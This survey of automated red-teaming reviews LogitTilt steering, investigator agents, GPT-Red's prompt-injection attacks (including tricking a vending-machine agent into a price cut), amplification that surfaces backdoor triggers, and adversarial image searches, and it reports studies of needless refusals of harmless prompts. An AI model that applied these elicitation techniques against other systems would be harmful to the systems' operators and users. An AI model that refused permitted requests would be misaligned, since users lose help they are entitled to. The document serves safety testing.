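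An average token probability can hide a single very unlikely token. If a reply has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.55, replacing one of them with a token at 0.0001 lowers the average only from 0.550 to 0.545, but makes the whole reply 5,500 times less likely. In a steered reply, the unlikely token may well be the one that turns the reply towards the unwanted behaviour, after which the remaining tokens are likely. Skapars and Manino therefore also report the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to unlikely tokens. LogitTilt scores higher on this measure too, at 37.1 against 27.5 per cent.

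Even the exact probability of a reply doesn't give the probability of the behaviour. A 100-token reply with a geometric mean token probability of 0.371 has a sequence probability of about 10⁻⁴³, while one with a mean of 0.275 has a sequence probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The first is ten trillion times as likely as the second, yet users might never see anything like it, because there are so many more replies of the second kind. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, all heads is the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 tries.

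LogitTilt favours such high-probability sequences because adding log-probabilities sharpens the distribution, making likely tokens even more likely. If its two distributions were identical, this would be the same as sampling at temperature $1/(1+\beta)$, or 0.4 at the setting used for this test. When Skapars and Manino cancelled the effect with a higher temperature, the average token probability fell to 51.6 per cent, about the level of plain sampling, but the behaviour rating stayed at 97.6 per cent. This suggests that the sharpening is largely responsible for the extra naturalness but not for the behaviour.

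The floor is a weak guarantee for the same reason. It rules out very unlikely individual tokens, and the least likely token in LogitTilt's replies had a probability of about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁷ in plain replies. But a 250-token reply could pass the floor with every token and still have a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In a conversation, the calculation for the second reply also takes the steered first reply as given, so it leaves out how unlikely the first reply was.

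Plain sampling gives better evidence. For six combinations of model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino sent the unmodified target the same messages and counted how many samples it took for the judge to rate the best one as highly, on average, as a single LogitTilt reply. The count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The sampled replies were not the same as LogitTilt's, but in these cases at least, the steering brought out something that the model does by itself.

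The ratings are still weak evidence of how often the model produces the behavior. On Qwen3.5-4B, plain sampling started 48 points behind LogitTilt on political bias and needed 63 samples to catch up. On self-harm it started with a similar gap, 44 points, but needed 898 samples. A tester who wants to estimate the rate has to use plain samples or importance weights.

### Training a model to write the prompts

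Another approach leaves the reply alone and trains a second model, called an investigator, to write prompts. In Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, the reward for a prompt $x$ is $\log p(y \mid x)$, the target's log-probability for a desired reply $y$. A search for a fixed reply uses the same score but starts afresh each time, whereas a trained investigator can write prompts for replies it has never seen. The training has three stages:

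1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target's replies to them, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired reply, and train it to prefer whichever prompt makes that reply more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

Li and colleagues added the penalty because, after the second stage, some investigators mostly prompted the target to repeat the desired reply. Such prompts get a high reward but reveal nothing about the target. With the penalty, later versions used other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally into the reply.

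They also reward fluent prompts. The full objective, averaged over the prompts that the investigator $p_\theta$ writes, is

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \beta_2 \log p(x) - \beta_1 \log p_\theta(x \mid y)$$

The second term favours text to which the target assigns high probability, and the third favours variety. When both weights are 1, the ideal investigator generates each prompt $x$ with probability $p(x \mid y)$, the chance that $x$ came before the reply $y$ if text were drawn from the target's own distribution. This defines a plausible prompt precisely, though text that is likely under the model may differ from what its users type.

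For behaviours described in words, one model writes a reply that fits the description, and another writes a prompt to elicit that reply. With Llama-3.1 8B as the target, the investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With Llama-3.3 70B, they succeeded on 98 per cent. Investigators trained to look for hallucinations made the target give false answers 85 per cent of the time.

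### The propensity bound

To catch failures in any wording, the reward could instead be a judge's rating of whatever the target writes, but the investigator learns nothing from that rating while every reply is a refusal. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, avoided this problem by sampling replies from a proposal distribution in which the behaviour is more likely. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes the result as "a smoother reward" supported by a mathematical lower bound.

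Let $S(x,y)$ be the judge's rating, shifted so that a complete failure scores 0 and anything less scores below 0. With a positive constant $\lambda$, define a softened failure probability in which complete failures count fully and partial ones count for less:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda S(x,y)}$$

The same step as in importance sampling turns this sum into an average over replies from the proposal $q$:

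$$\log F(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

$$\log F(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[\lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. To calculate a prompt's reward, the program draws a reply from the proposal distribution and computes the quantity in the brackets.

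Suppose the proposal answers a prompt with complete failures, each 100 million times less likely under the target than under the proposal. The reward is −18.4. If the failures are only 10 million times less likely with a new prompt, the reward rises to −16.1. The investigator can then tell that the new prompt is better, even though the target would almost certainly refuse both.

The bound can be far too low. If half of the proposal's replies are 100 times less likely under the target than under the proposal, and the other half are 100 million times less likely, the average ratio is 0.005 but the bound is 0.00001. Importance sampling avoids this bias by averaging the ratios themselves. The bound is exact only when the proposal produces failures in the same proportions as the target does.

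According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents Transluce's work, investigators trained this way found previously unknown failures in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the bound against two methods that use only the judge's rating, with mixed results. The first, direct training, always attacks the original target. The second, the paper's own curriculum method, starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and moves to more resistant versions as the investigator improves, ending with the original.

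When they trained a separate investigator for each harmful behaviour, the bound almost always failed. In twelve combinations of behaviour and target, it reached a success rate above 1 per cent only once, at 10 per cent. The curriculum did best in all twelve, although its rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 61 per cent. When they trained one investigator on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others, the bound came out ahead:

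| Target model | Direct training | Curriculum | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Burzyński and colleagues could only partly explain the difference. In 40 of 48 single-behaviour runs with the bound, the investigator never stopped refusing to write attacks. But when they started from an investigator that didn't refuse, only one run in three succeeded. In a trial on another behaviour, the success rate was 20 per cent with $\lambda = 1.1$, but zero with 0.9 and less than 1 per cent with 1.3. They also used a different proposal from Transluce's, smaller batches, and the likelihood of the whole reply instead of its first 64 tokens, so another setup might do better.

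Some failed runs partly succeeded. For one behaviour on gpt-oss-120b, 98 per cent of the replies met at least one of the judge's six criteria for harmful detail, but only about 1 per cent met four. This may be because an investigator can raise the likelihood term by making the general subject of the reply more likely, without making the dangerous details much more likely.

### Amplifying what training changed

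LogitTilt and the propensity bound both need someone to name the behaviour first. A developer who has just finished a training run may not know what to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares the model before and after the training and exaggerates the difference at every token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

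If training raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, then amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it by roughly another factor of ten, to about 0.01. Sampling from the amplified model shows what further training in the same direction might have done.

Goodfire tried this on three small models:

| Case | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to an unrelated question, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
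| Compliance with one harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden phrase that the model normally produces only after a secret trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the second case, amplification gave early warning of a real behaviour. By the end of that training run, the unamplified model complied with the request once in 100 samples.

In the first two cases, Goodfire sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95, settings that cut off unlikely tokens. Amplification may have lifted some tokens above that cut-off, which would make the gains larger than under plain sampling. The third case used plain sampling, and the behaviour still became 100 times as common. The researchers warn that the method detects behaviours but overestimates how common they are. It also cannot amplify a failure that was already equally likely before the training.

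### What GPT-Red trains on

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the largest published effort to train an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its other models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, where GPT-Red is rewarded if its attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. On tasks that try to get past refusals, the reward is a score for how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and neither reward uses likelihood.

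GPT-Red can try out an attack on the target several times before submitting a final version. The tool it uses for these trials returns the target's token log-likelihoods, along with the target's actions and comments from judge models. In a test with another attacker model, this kind of repeated trial succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. However, the tool returns all its feedback together, so the gain can't be attributed to the likelihoods alone.

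OpenAI deals with rare successes by training the attacker and its targets at the same time. The targets get harder to break as the attacker improves, which has much the same effect as Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum. Wallace and colleagues also need many different targets, because an attacker that faced only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Li and colleagues had the same problem with their investigators and solved it with a penalty instead.

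GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest and succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. It also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including getting a price cut to 50 cents. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4 per cent of the time in the contest scenarios.

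These results show that an attacker can do very well without a likelihood reward if it succeeds often enough to learn. The gpt-oss-120b results fit this, since direct training on several behaviours came within seven points of the propensity bound. The bound made a large difference on Gemma 4, where two of three direct runs had essentially no successes.

### How plausible the situation is

Rules keep GPT-Red's attacks realistic. It may change only material that an outsider could control, such as one search result, and the program rejects any attempt to get past refusals unless it resembles a plausible conversation. Skapars and Manino have the judge lower its rating when the auditor simply tells the target to show the behaviour. They concede that Bloom's scenarios can still be artificial, and that a capable model may recognise a test and act differently.

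A prompt that always causes a failure does no harm if nobody ever sends it. The rate that users experience is a sum over prompts:

$$\sum_x P(\text{a user sends } x)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

The methods above all work on the second factor. Schwettmann says Transluce's investigators find which situations bring out a behaviour but not how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviours on real user data or building realistic simulated users. Rahn and colleagues search for categories of user queries instead of single prompts, so that what they find is general enough to come up in real use.

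Anthropic advises caution with failure rates from its own directed searches. The details of a scenario often fit the model the researchers were working with, so a lower rate on another model may only mean that nobody has found the version of the scenario that makes it fail.

Transluce's more recent work at least takes its final measurements without steering. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for single prompts that cause odd or harmful replies in six open models, then sampled many replies from the unmodified models to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. They catalogued over 1,300 patterns, which occurred in anywhere from 1 per cent of replies to nearly all of them. One model switched to Russian when asked in English about an ethical dilemma.

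The search also exposed mistakes in the judges. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited this error. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review transcripts from the search, and revised each judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

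## Using uncertainty about answers to choose what to test

The methods described so far look for a particular failure, such as a response that begins by complying or a behaviour that someone has described. A tester can also measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, without knowing the right answer or naming a failure in advance. This could help most where checking answers is expensive, for example when a doctor or a programmer has to read each one.

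### Fuzzing with a different idea of "promising"

Fuzzing is an old way of testing software. The fuzzer starts with a pool of ordinary inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the new input looks promising, which in ordinary software usually means that it reached code no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. It repeats this thousands of times. A language model runs much the same code for every prompt, so a fuzzer for language models needs another way to decide which inputs to keep.

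Jailbreak fuzzers such as GPTFuzzer (2023) and its extension *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) favour prompts that have already worked. The fuzzer in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) starts with 97 prompts and picks uniformly at random which one to change next, and it uses no feedback from the target.

A fuzzer guided by uncertainty would keep a modified prompt if the change increased the target model's uncertainty about its answer, even if the answer was still correct. Beyer and colleagues' search for suffixes that spread probability evenly across possible first tokens works similarly.

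### Entropy and the DeepGini score

Suppose a model divides its probability among several classes, with $p_c$ on class $c$. Two common measures of its uncertainty are

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{DeepGini} = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

Two measures of uncertainty are entropy and the measure in *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give different classes. For probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the *DeepGini* measure is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and for (0.99, 0.01) it is 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001, or about 0.02. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.06. With only two classes, both measures and the probability of the top class rank inputs in the same order, because all three depend only on how far the larger probability is above one half.

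These scores don't show which answer is more likely. If the two classes are "refuses" and "complies", a prompt that the model always refuses and one that it always complies with both score zero. A fuzzer that maximised the score would settle on prompts that work half the time, whereas one that maximised the probability of compliance would continue towards prompts that work more often.

### Sorting images for people to label

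Feng and colleagues designed DeepGini for teams with many unlabelled images and too few people to label them. The team runs the network on every image, ranks the images by DeepGini's uncertainty score and labels the most uncertain first. To measure how early this order finds the errors, researchers plot the share of errors found against the share of images checked and take the area under the curve. A random order gives an area of about 50 per cent.

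On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepGini reached 98.4 per cent. The methods it was meant to replace, which choose images that activate parts of the network in new or unusual ways, reached between 2.3 and 65.8 per cent.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) repeated the comparison with 100 training runs per dataset and also tried one minus the top class's probability as a score.

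| Dataset | DeepGini | Top probability alone | DeepGini with corrupted inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 70.9% | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 68.9% |

The simplest score and entropy both did as well as DeepGini. The advantage over random order also depended heavily on the dataset and was much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

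Weiss and Tonella also found that the original study's second test, on adversarial images, had favoured DeepGini. An adversarial attack usually changes an image just enough to make the network choose a wrong class. The right class keeps a high probability, so the image is easy to detect with an uncertainty score. With more realistic corruptions, such as noise and blur, DeepGini scored over ten points lower on MNIST.

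These methods reduce the number of labels needed but not the number of queries, because the team has to run the network on every image before it can sort them. Feng and colleagues regard running the network as negligible compared with labelling, which is reasonable for a small image classifier. With a large language model and an automatic judge, generating the replies may be the main expense, and the tester has to pay for them before getting the uncertainty scores.

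### Language models that classify code

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested whether these results hold for 17 language models trained to classify code. The models judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code has a security flaw, and whether it contains technical debt (shortcuts that make it harder to maintain). For each model, the researchers chose 200 inputs and counted the wrong answers.

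The study combined four uncertainty scores with twelve rules for using the scores to select inputs. It also tested three scores for how atypical an input is, based on the model's internal representations of its training data. The table gives the best combination in each case. The figure for random selection on security flaws is inferred from the models' overall accuracy.

| Task | Random selection | Best with uncertainty | Best with atypicality |
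|---|---|---|---|
| Same function | 40.6 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 102.5 | 126.2 |
| Security flaws | about 77 | 95.2 | 81.8 |

Using uncertainty to choose tests more than doubled the number of errors found on the first task and raised it by about a quarter on the other two. A tester who had to pick a rule in advance would do worse. One of the twelve rules, combined with the models' confidence, found only 60 security errors, fewer than random selection would.

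Atypicality did better on two tasks and worse on the third. A model can be very sure of a wrong answer to an input unlike anything it trained on, and uncertainty alone would miss that error. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) therefore combines uncertainty and atypicality for classifiers. Measuring atypicality this way requires white-box access and some of the training data, which testers of commercial models rarely have.

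Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code because these scores are defined for a single label and cannot be applied directly to a sequence of tokens.

### Uncertainty about written answers

The simplest extension to written answers is token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the reply. It mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

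Semantic entropy removes the effect of differences in wording. Like Nakkiran and colleagues' measure of confidence, it groups sampled answers by meaning, but it then computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If six of ten answers name Canberra and four name Sydney, the semantic entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both measures as ways to flag unreliable answers, which is a different task from choosing the next question. It also notes that semantic entropy always requires several samples.

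Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers per question, which matters a great deal when queries are limited. Suppose a model gets a fifth of all questions wrong and the tester can make 1,000 queries. Asking 1,000 different questions and checking every answer finds about 200 errors. Sampling ten answers per question covers only 100 questions, so even a perfect ranking could find only about 20 errors. If the tester can instead check only 20 answers, choosing at random finds about four errors, while a perfect ranking finds about 20. Semantic entropy can therefore save a lot of checking, but it finds fewer errors per query when failures are this common.

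The most thorough test of how well such scores rank failures is in code generation, where running the program shows whether it works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried 17 scores on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each score by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing program gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen working one. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5. On two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the results were:

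| Signal | AUC across models and problem sets |
|---|---|
| Probability of the first token, before writing | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| Sequence probability of the program | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| Token entropy | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Probability-based comparison of several samples | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Similarity in wording between samples | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| Another model's verdict on the program | 0.51 to 0.63 |

None of the 17 scores exceeded 0.70 anywhere, and none was consistently best. The signal in the first row is one of six that Rathnasuriya and Yang computed from the prompt alone. Only signals of this kind could save the compute needed to generate replies, but most of the six were close to chance on MBPP+.

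### Confident errors

One of the problems is to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together. CodeLlama wrote a correct program that compares every pair, and another that compares only neighbours in the list and fails the tests. The two programs had about the same average token probability. Each line of the faulty program is an ordinary one to write at that point, so the token probabilities don't show that the program as a whole is wrong.

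Working programs had an average token probability only about 0.01 higher than failing ones across all HumanEval+ problems. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, two of the four models gave failing programs a higher average probability than working ones. CodeLlama's failing programs averaged 0.956 and its working ones 0.943. The gap was larger among the least certain tenth of tokens, where its failing programs averaged 0.730 and its working ones 0.602.

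Rathnasuriya and Yang report how many programs work among those in which the model is most confident. This also gives the share of failures that a tester would find after skipping the most confident quarter to concentrate on the rest:

| Model and problem set | Failures among all programs | Among the most confident quarter | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 34% | 20% | 39% |
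| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 29% | 33% | 28% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 93% | 100% | 91% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, testing the programs the model is least certain about finds somewhat more failures per test than testing programs at random. For the other two models it finds slightly fewer, because the skipped programs fail more often than average. Testing only the very least certain programs might give a larger gain, though AUCs below 0.70 limit how large it could be. Nearly all of CodeLlama's programs fail on BigCodeBench, so that result is of little use for deciding how to search, but it shows that uncertainty can rank programs in the wrong order.

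Further training does not necessarily help. After instruction tuning, OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while its AUC stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose, but its AUC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. A tester would have to recheck the signal after each update.

Better calibration does not solve the problem either. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted a curve that converts confidence in a program into a probability that it works. The probabilities became much more accurate on average, but they were hardly better at predicting individual results than the overall pass rate applied to every program. A curve that always rises also keeps the programs in the same order, so the tester would pick the same ones as before.

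Sampling more answers cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten answers were correct. These errors are often the ones a developer most wants to know about, because users see no sign of doubt and asking again doesn't help.

A search guided by uncertainty can therefore find many errors while missing a whole class of failures. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, with 60 of the errors among the 200 least certain answers. Checking those 200 would find three times as many errors as checking 200 at random. But it would miss the other 40, and if they share a cause, the tester would not discover it. Using 150 of the checks on the least certain answers and 50 on random choices from the rest would lower the expected total to about 48 errors,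 but two or three of them would be errors the model was confident about. DeepEST, one of the best selection rules in Asgari and colleagues' comparison, also makes some of its choices at random.

### Refusals that change with the wording

Uncertainty can also show up as inconsistency between prompts. If a model answers a question but refuses a paraphrase of it, at least one of those decisions is probably wrong. A tester can detect this from the model's text output alone, without knowing which decision is the mistake.

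Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested for inconsistent refusals on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by rewording 2,000 originals. They sent each prompt at temperature 0 and detected refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then scored how much the refused prompt differed from each of the five in token representations, token probabilities and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. They called a refusal confused if its average score passed a fixed threshold.

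About half of the refusals by two Llama 2 models were confused. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused similar shares of the prompts, but Mistral had far more confused refusals than Qwen, which had almost none. About 28 per cent of refusals were confused when the prompt sounded risky, compared with around 60 per cent for safe rewordings. A tester looking for needless refusals might therefore start with innocent-sounding variants of questions that the model already answers.

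However, a high score could also reflect a real difference in meaning, because the score rises as the refused prompt differs more from its answered neighbours. Those neighbours come from the whole collection and need not be rewordings of the same question. Anonto and colleagues calculated the scores after sending every prompt and did not use them to choose new ones, so they do not compare score-guided search with random or outcome-guided search.

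They also studied only harmless prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change the probability of failure by several powers of ten, which suggests that split decisions on harmful prompts would be worth following up. But if a model has refused every wording tried so far, there are no split decisions to follow up.

### Following the errors already found

Stochastic error ascent, a method from Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, ignores the model's confidence and relies on errors having similar subjects. It needs only text access and searches Wikipedia for facts that a model gets wrong:

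1. Choose 40 paragraphs from different subject areas, and have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions on each, including rewordings.
2. Ask the target model the questions, and mark every paragraph on which it gets more than half of them wrong.
3. Find paragraphs similar to the marked ones, and test 40 of these next.
4. Stop following a marked paragraph if the ones it led to have a low average error rate.

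After 20 rounds, the target has answered 20,000 questions. The method produced an average error rate of 38 per cent over eight models, compared with 30 per cent for the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds difficult tests by topic. When Song and colleagues replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones for four of the models, the error rate barely rose from round to round, which is direct evidence that observed errors are a better guide than chance. They also trained a small model to predict the target's errors, but it was right less than 70 per cent of the time.

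ProbeLLM, from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, builds a tree of questions, in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. Some new questions are small variations on the old one, and others deliberately move to a different topic. To decide which question $v$ to build on next, the program looks at the $N(v)$ questions that have already grown out of it and the number $E(v)$ that the target got wrong:

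$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $u$ is the question one level above $v$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger for questions that have led to many errors, and the second is larger for questions that the program has rarely tried. With $\beta = 1$ and $N(u) = 11$, a question that led to six errors in ten attempts scores 0.60 + 0.49 = 1.09. A question that led to none in a single attempt scores 0 + 1.55 = 1.55, so the program tries that one next. The second term reflects the tester's uncertainty about where the errors are, not the model's uncertainty about its answers, so the program can still find errors that the model makes confidently.

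When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered them, 71 to 90 per cent of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors, depending on the benchmark that supplied the starting questions. AutoDetect, an earlier automatic method, reached 38 to 67 per cent, and PAIR reached 35 to 46 per cent. The errors ProbeLLM found were also more varied than those found by the original benchmarks, forming 10 to 19 groups of related mistakes on four models, compared with 2 to 6.

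Neither set of comparisons includes a search guided by the target's uncertainty, so they don't establish whether that finds more errors per query than a search guided by earlier errors. Both methods also worked on failures common enough to appear in the first few rounds. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies, there would be no early errors to guide the search, and a signal that changes before the first failure would be more useful.

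Using known errors to find more also requires knowing the right answers. Song and colleagues take them from the Wikipedia paragraphs, and Huang and colleagues use only questions whose answers a program or a web search can confirm. When an expert has to check each answer, a tester could choose most of the first ones by the model's uncertainty, add some at random to catch confident errors, and then look for more questions like those the model got wrong.

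## Asking the model which of two inputs is closer to failure

A search for a rare failure needs some sign of progress before the first failure appears. Log-probabilities provide one, but many commercial services don't return them. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried asking the target model itself which of two inputs was closer to failure. This requires only text access.

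### Why ratings on a scale fail

A model's stated confidence can be too coarse to guide a search for its failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They altered an image in small steps to make the model less likely to recognise a dog in it, using the model's true scores to choose the steps. At each step they also asked the model to rate, from 1 to 100, its confidence that the picture contained a dog. Nearly all the answers were 0, 5 or 95. The rating stayed the same while the true score changed gradually, so a search using only the rating could not have identified which changes helped. Commercial models gave similarly clustered ratings, and models often refused to rate harmful prompts.

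Newer models also give the same few ratings most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models about 3,100 questions and had them rate each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of its total. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 in 42 per cent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68 per cent, but only 79 per cent of those answers were right.

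Such ratings still carry some information. The chance that a correct answer got a higher rating than a wrong one was between 0.74 and 0.88, which is enough to roughly sort a large set of different questions. But a search must distinguish two versions of one input that differ by a few tokens or pixels, and both will usually get the same rating. A finer scale is unlikely to help, since the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values available, and their ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a coarser scale from 0 to 20.

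Coarse ratings can guide a search if the searcher pools enough of them. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) had two small open models classify short texts. For each text, the model made several guesses and graded its confidence in each one from "lowest" to "highest". They converted the grades to one to five points and scored each class by roughly its share of the total. Suppose a model makes four guesses of "true" worth four points each and two of "false" worth two points each. "True" then has 16 of 20 points, or 0.80. If one of the "true" guesses drops to three points, the share falls to 15 of 19, or 0.79, a change that a single rating would probably miss.

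The program replaced up to five words with synonyms and kept a replacement if it lowered the share of the current class. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this changed 45.7 per cent of Llama-3-8B's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 29.7 per cent for the best earlier method that saw only the final answer. The model had answered only about 60 per cent of these questions correctly, so many of its answers were probably easy to change. On film reviews with Mistral 7B, the lead was only two percentage points.

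### How comparisons guide the search

Zhang and colleagues replaced the rating with a choice between two inputs. Their program runs the same kind of random search, a form of hill climbing, that others had guided with log-probabilities. After each small change to a picture or a suffix, it shows the target model the old and new versions, prompts it to choose the one closer to the failure, and continues from that version.

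There is independent evidence that models compare better than they rate. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed five models pairs of multiple-choice questions along with the models' own answers, and asked which answer they were more confident about. Each question met up to 15 others. A rating system like those used in chess then turned the results into one score per question. In the Bradley-Terry version, a question with score $s_i$ beats one with score $s_j$ with probability

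$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

so a question with a score of 3 should win three-quarters of its matches against one with a score of 1.

To test the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues dropped the least confident answers and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over every possible cut-off. Across 14 sets of questions, this average was 3.5 points higher with comparisons than with direct ratings. They suspect that models rarely see graded statements of confidence in training and so have little basis for choosing between 85 and 90 per cent, whereas in a comparison they can judge one question against the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the least, 1.1 points, because its direct ratings were already good.

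The comparisons worked less well when the model could not see its answers. GPT-4o's result fell from 87.2 to 81.9 per cent, below the 84 per cent it achieved with direct ratings. Zhang and colleagues similarly ask the target to judge two prompts without seeing how it would reply to either.

They therefore checked the verdicts on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where they could read the true scores for both versions of an image. On average, the verdicts agreed with the scores. The model sometimes picked a new version that was worse, but only when the two scores were nearly equal. It more often rejected a new version that was better.

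Rejecting helpful changes slows the search, while accepting harmful ones can move it away from the failure. Suppose that ten of every 100 random changes help and 90 do harm. If the model wrongly rejects half of the helpful changes, five still get through, and the search takes twice as long. If it also accepts a tenth of the harmful ones, it lets in nine bad changes with the five good ones. When all the changes are the same size, the search then moves away from the failure. Qwen's pattern of errors is the less harmful one, although a slow search may still run out of queries before it succeeds.

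The check covered only images and one open model. Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models accepted new versions more readily. That could mean fewer wrong rejections or more wrong acceptances, and an outsider can't tell which without the true scores.

### Results on images, prompt injections and harmful requests

The first test used 57 photographs that every target model had recognised correctly. The program could send up to 1,000 queries per photograph and change each pixel's colour values by at most 32 out of 255. It succeeded if the model answered that the object was not in the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting from pictures prepared to fool open image models, which works only if the same changes also fool the target.

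| Target model | Comparisons alone | Log-probabilities alone | Prepared picture alone | Prepared picture, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
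| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | Unavailable | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | Unavailable | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | Unavailable | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Unavailable | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Comparisons were a much weaker guide than log-probabilities, except on Llama-3.2-90B. They were most useful as a second stage, and on Claude Opus 4 they doubled the success rate of the prepared pictures. In a harder version of the test, the model had to identify the picture as a particular wrong object, and comparisons made no progress on the Qwen and Llama models.

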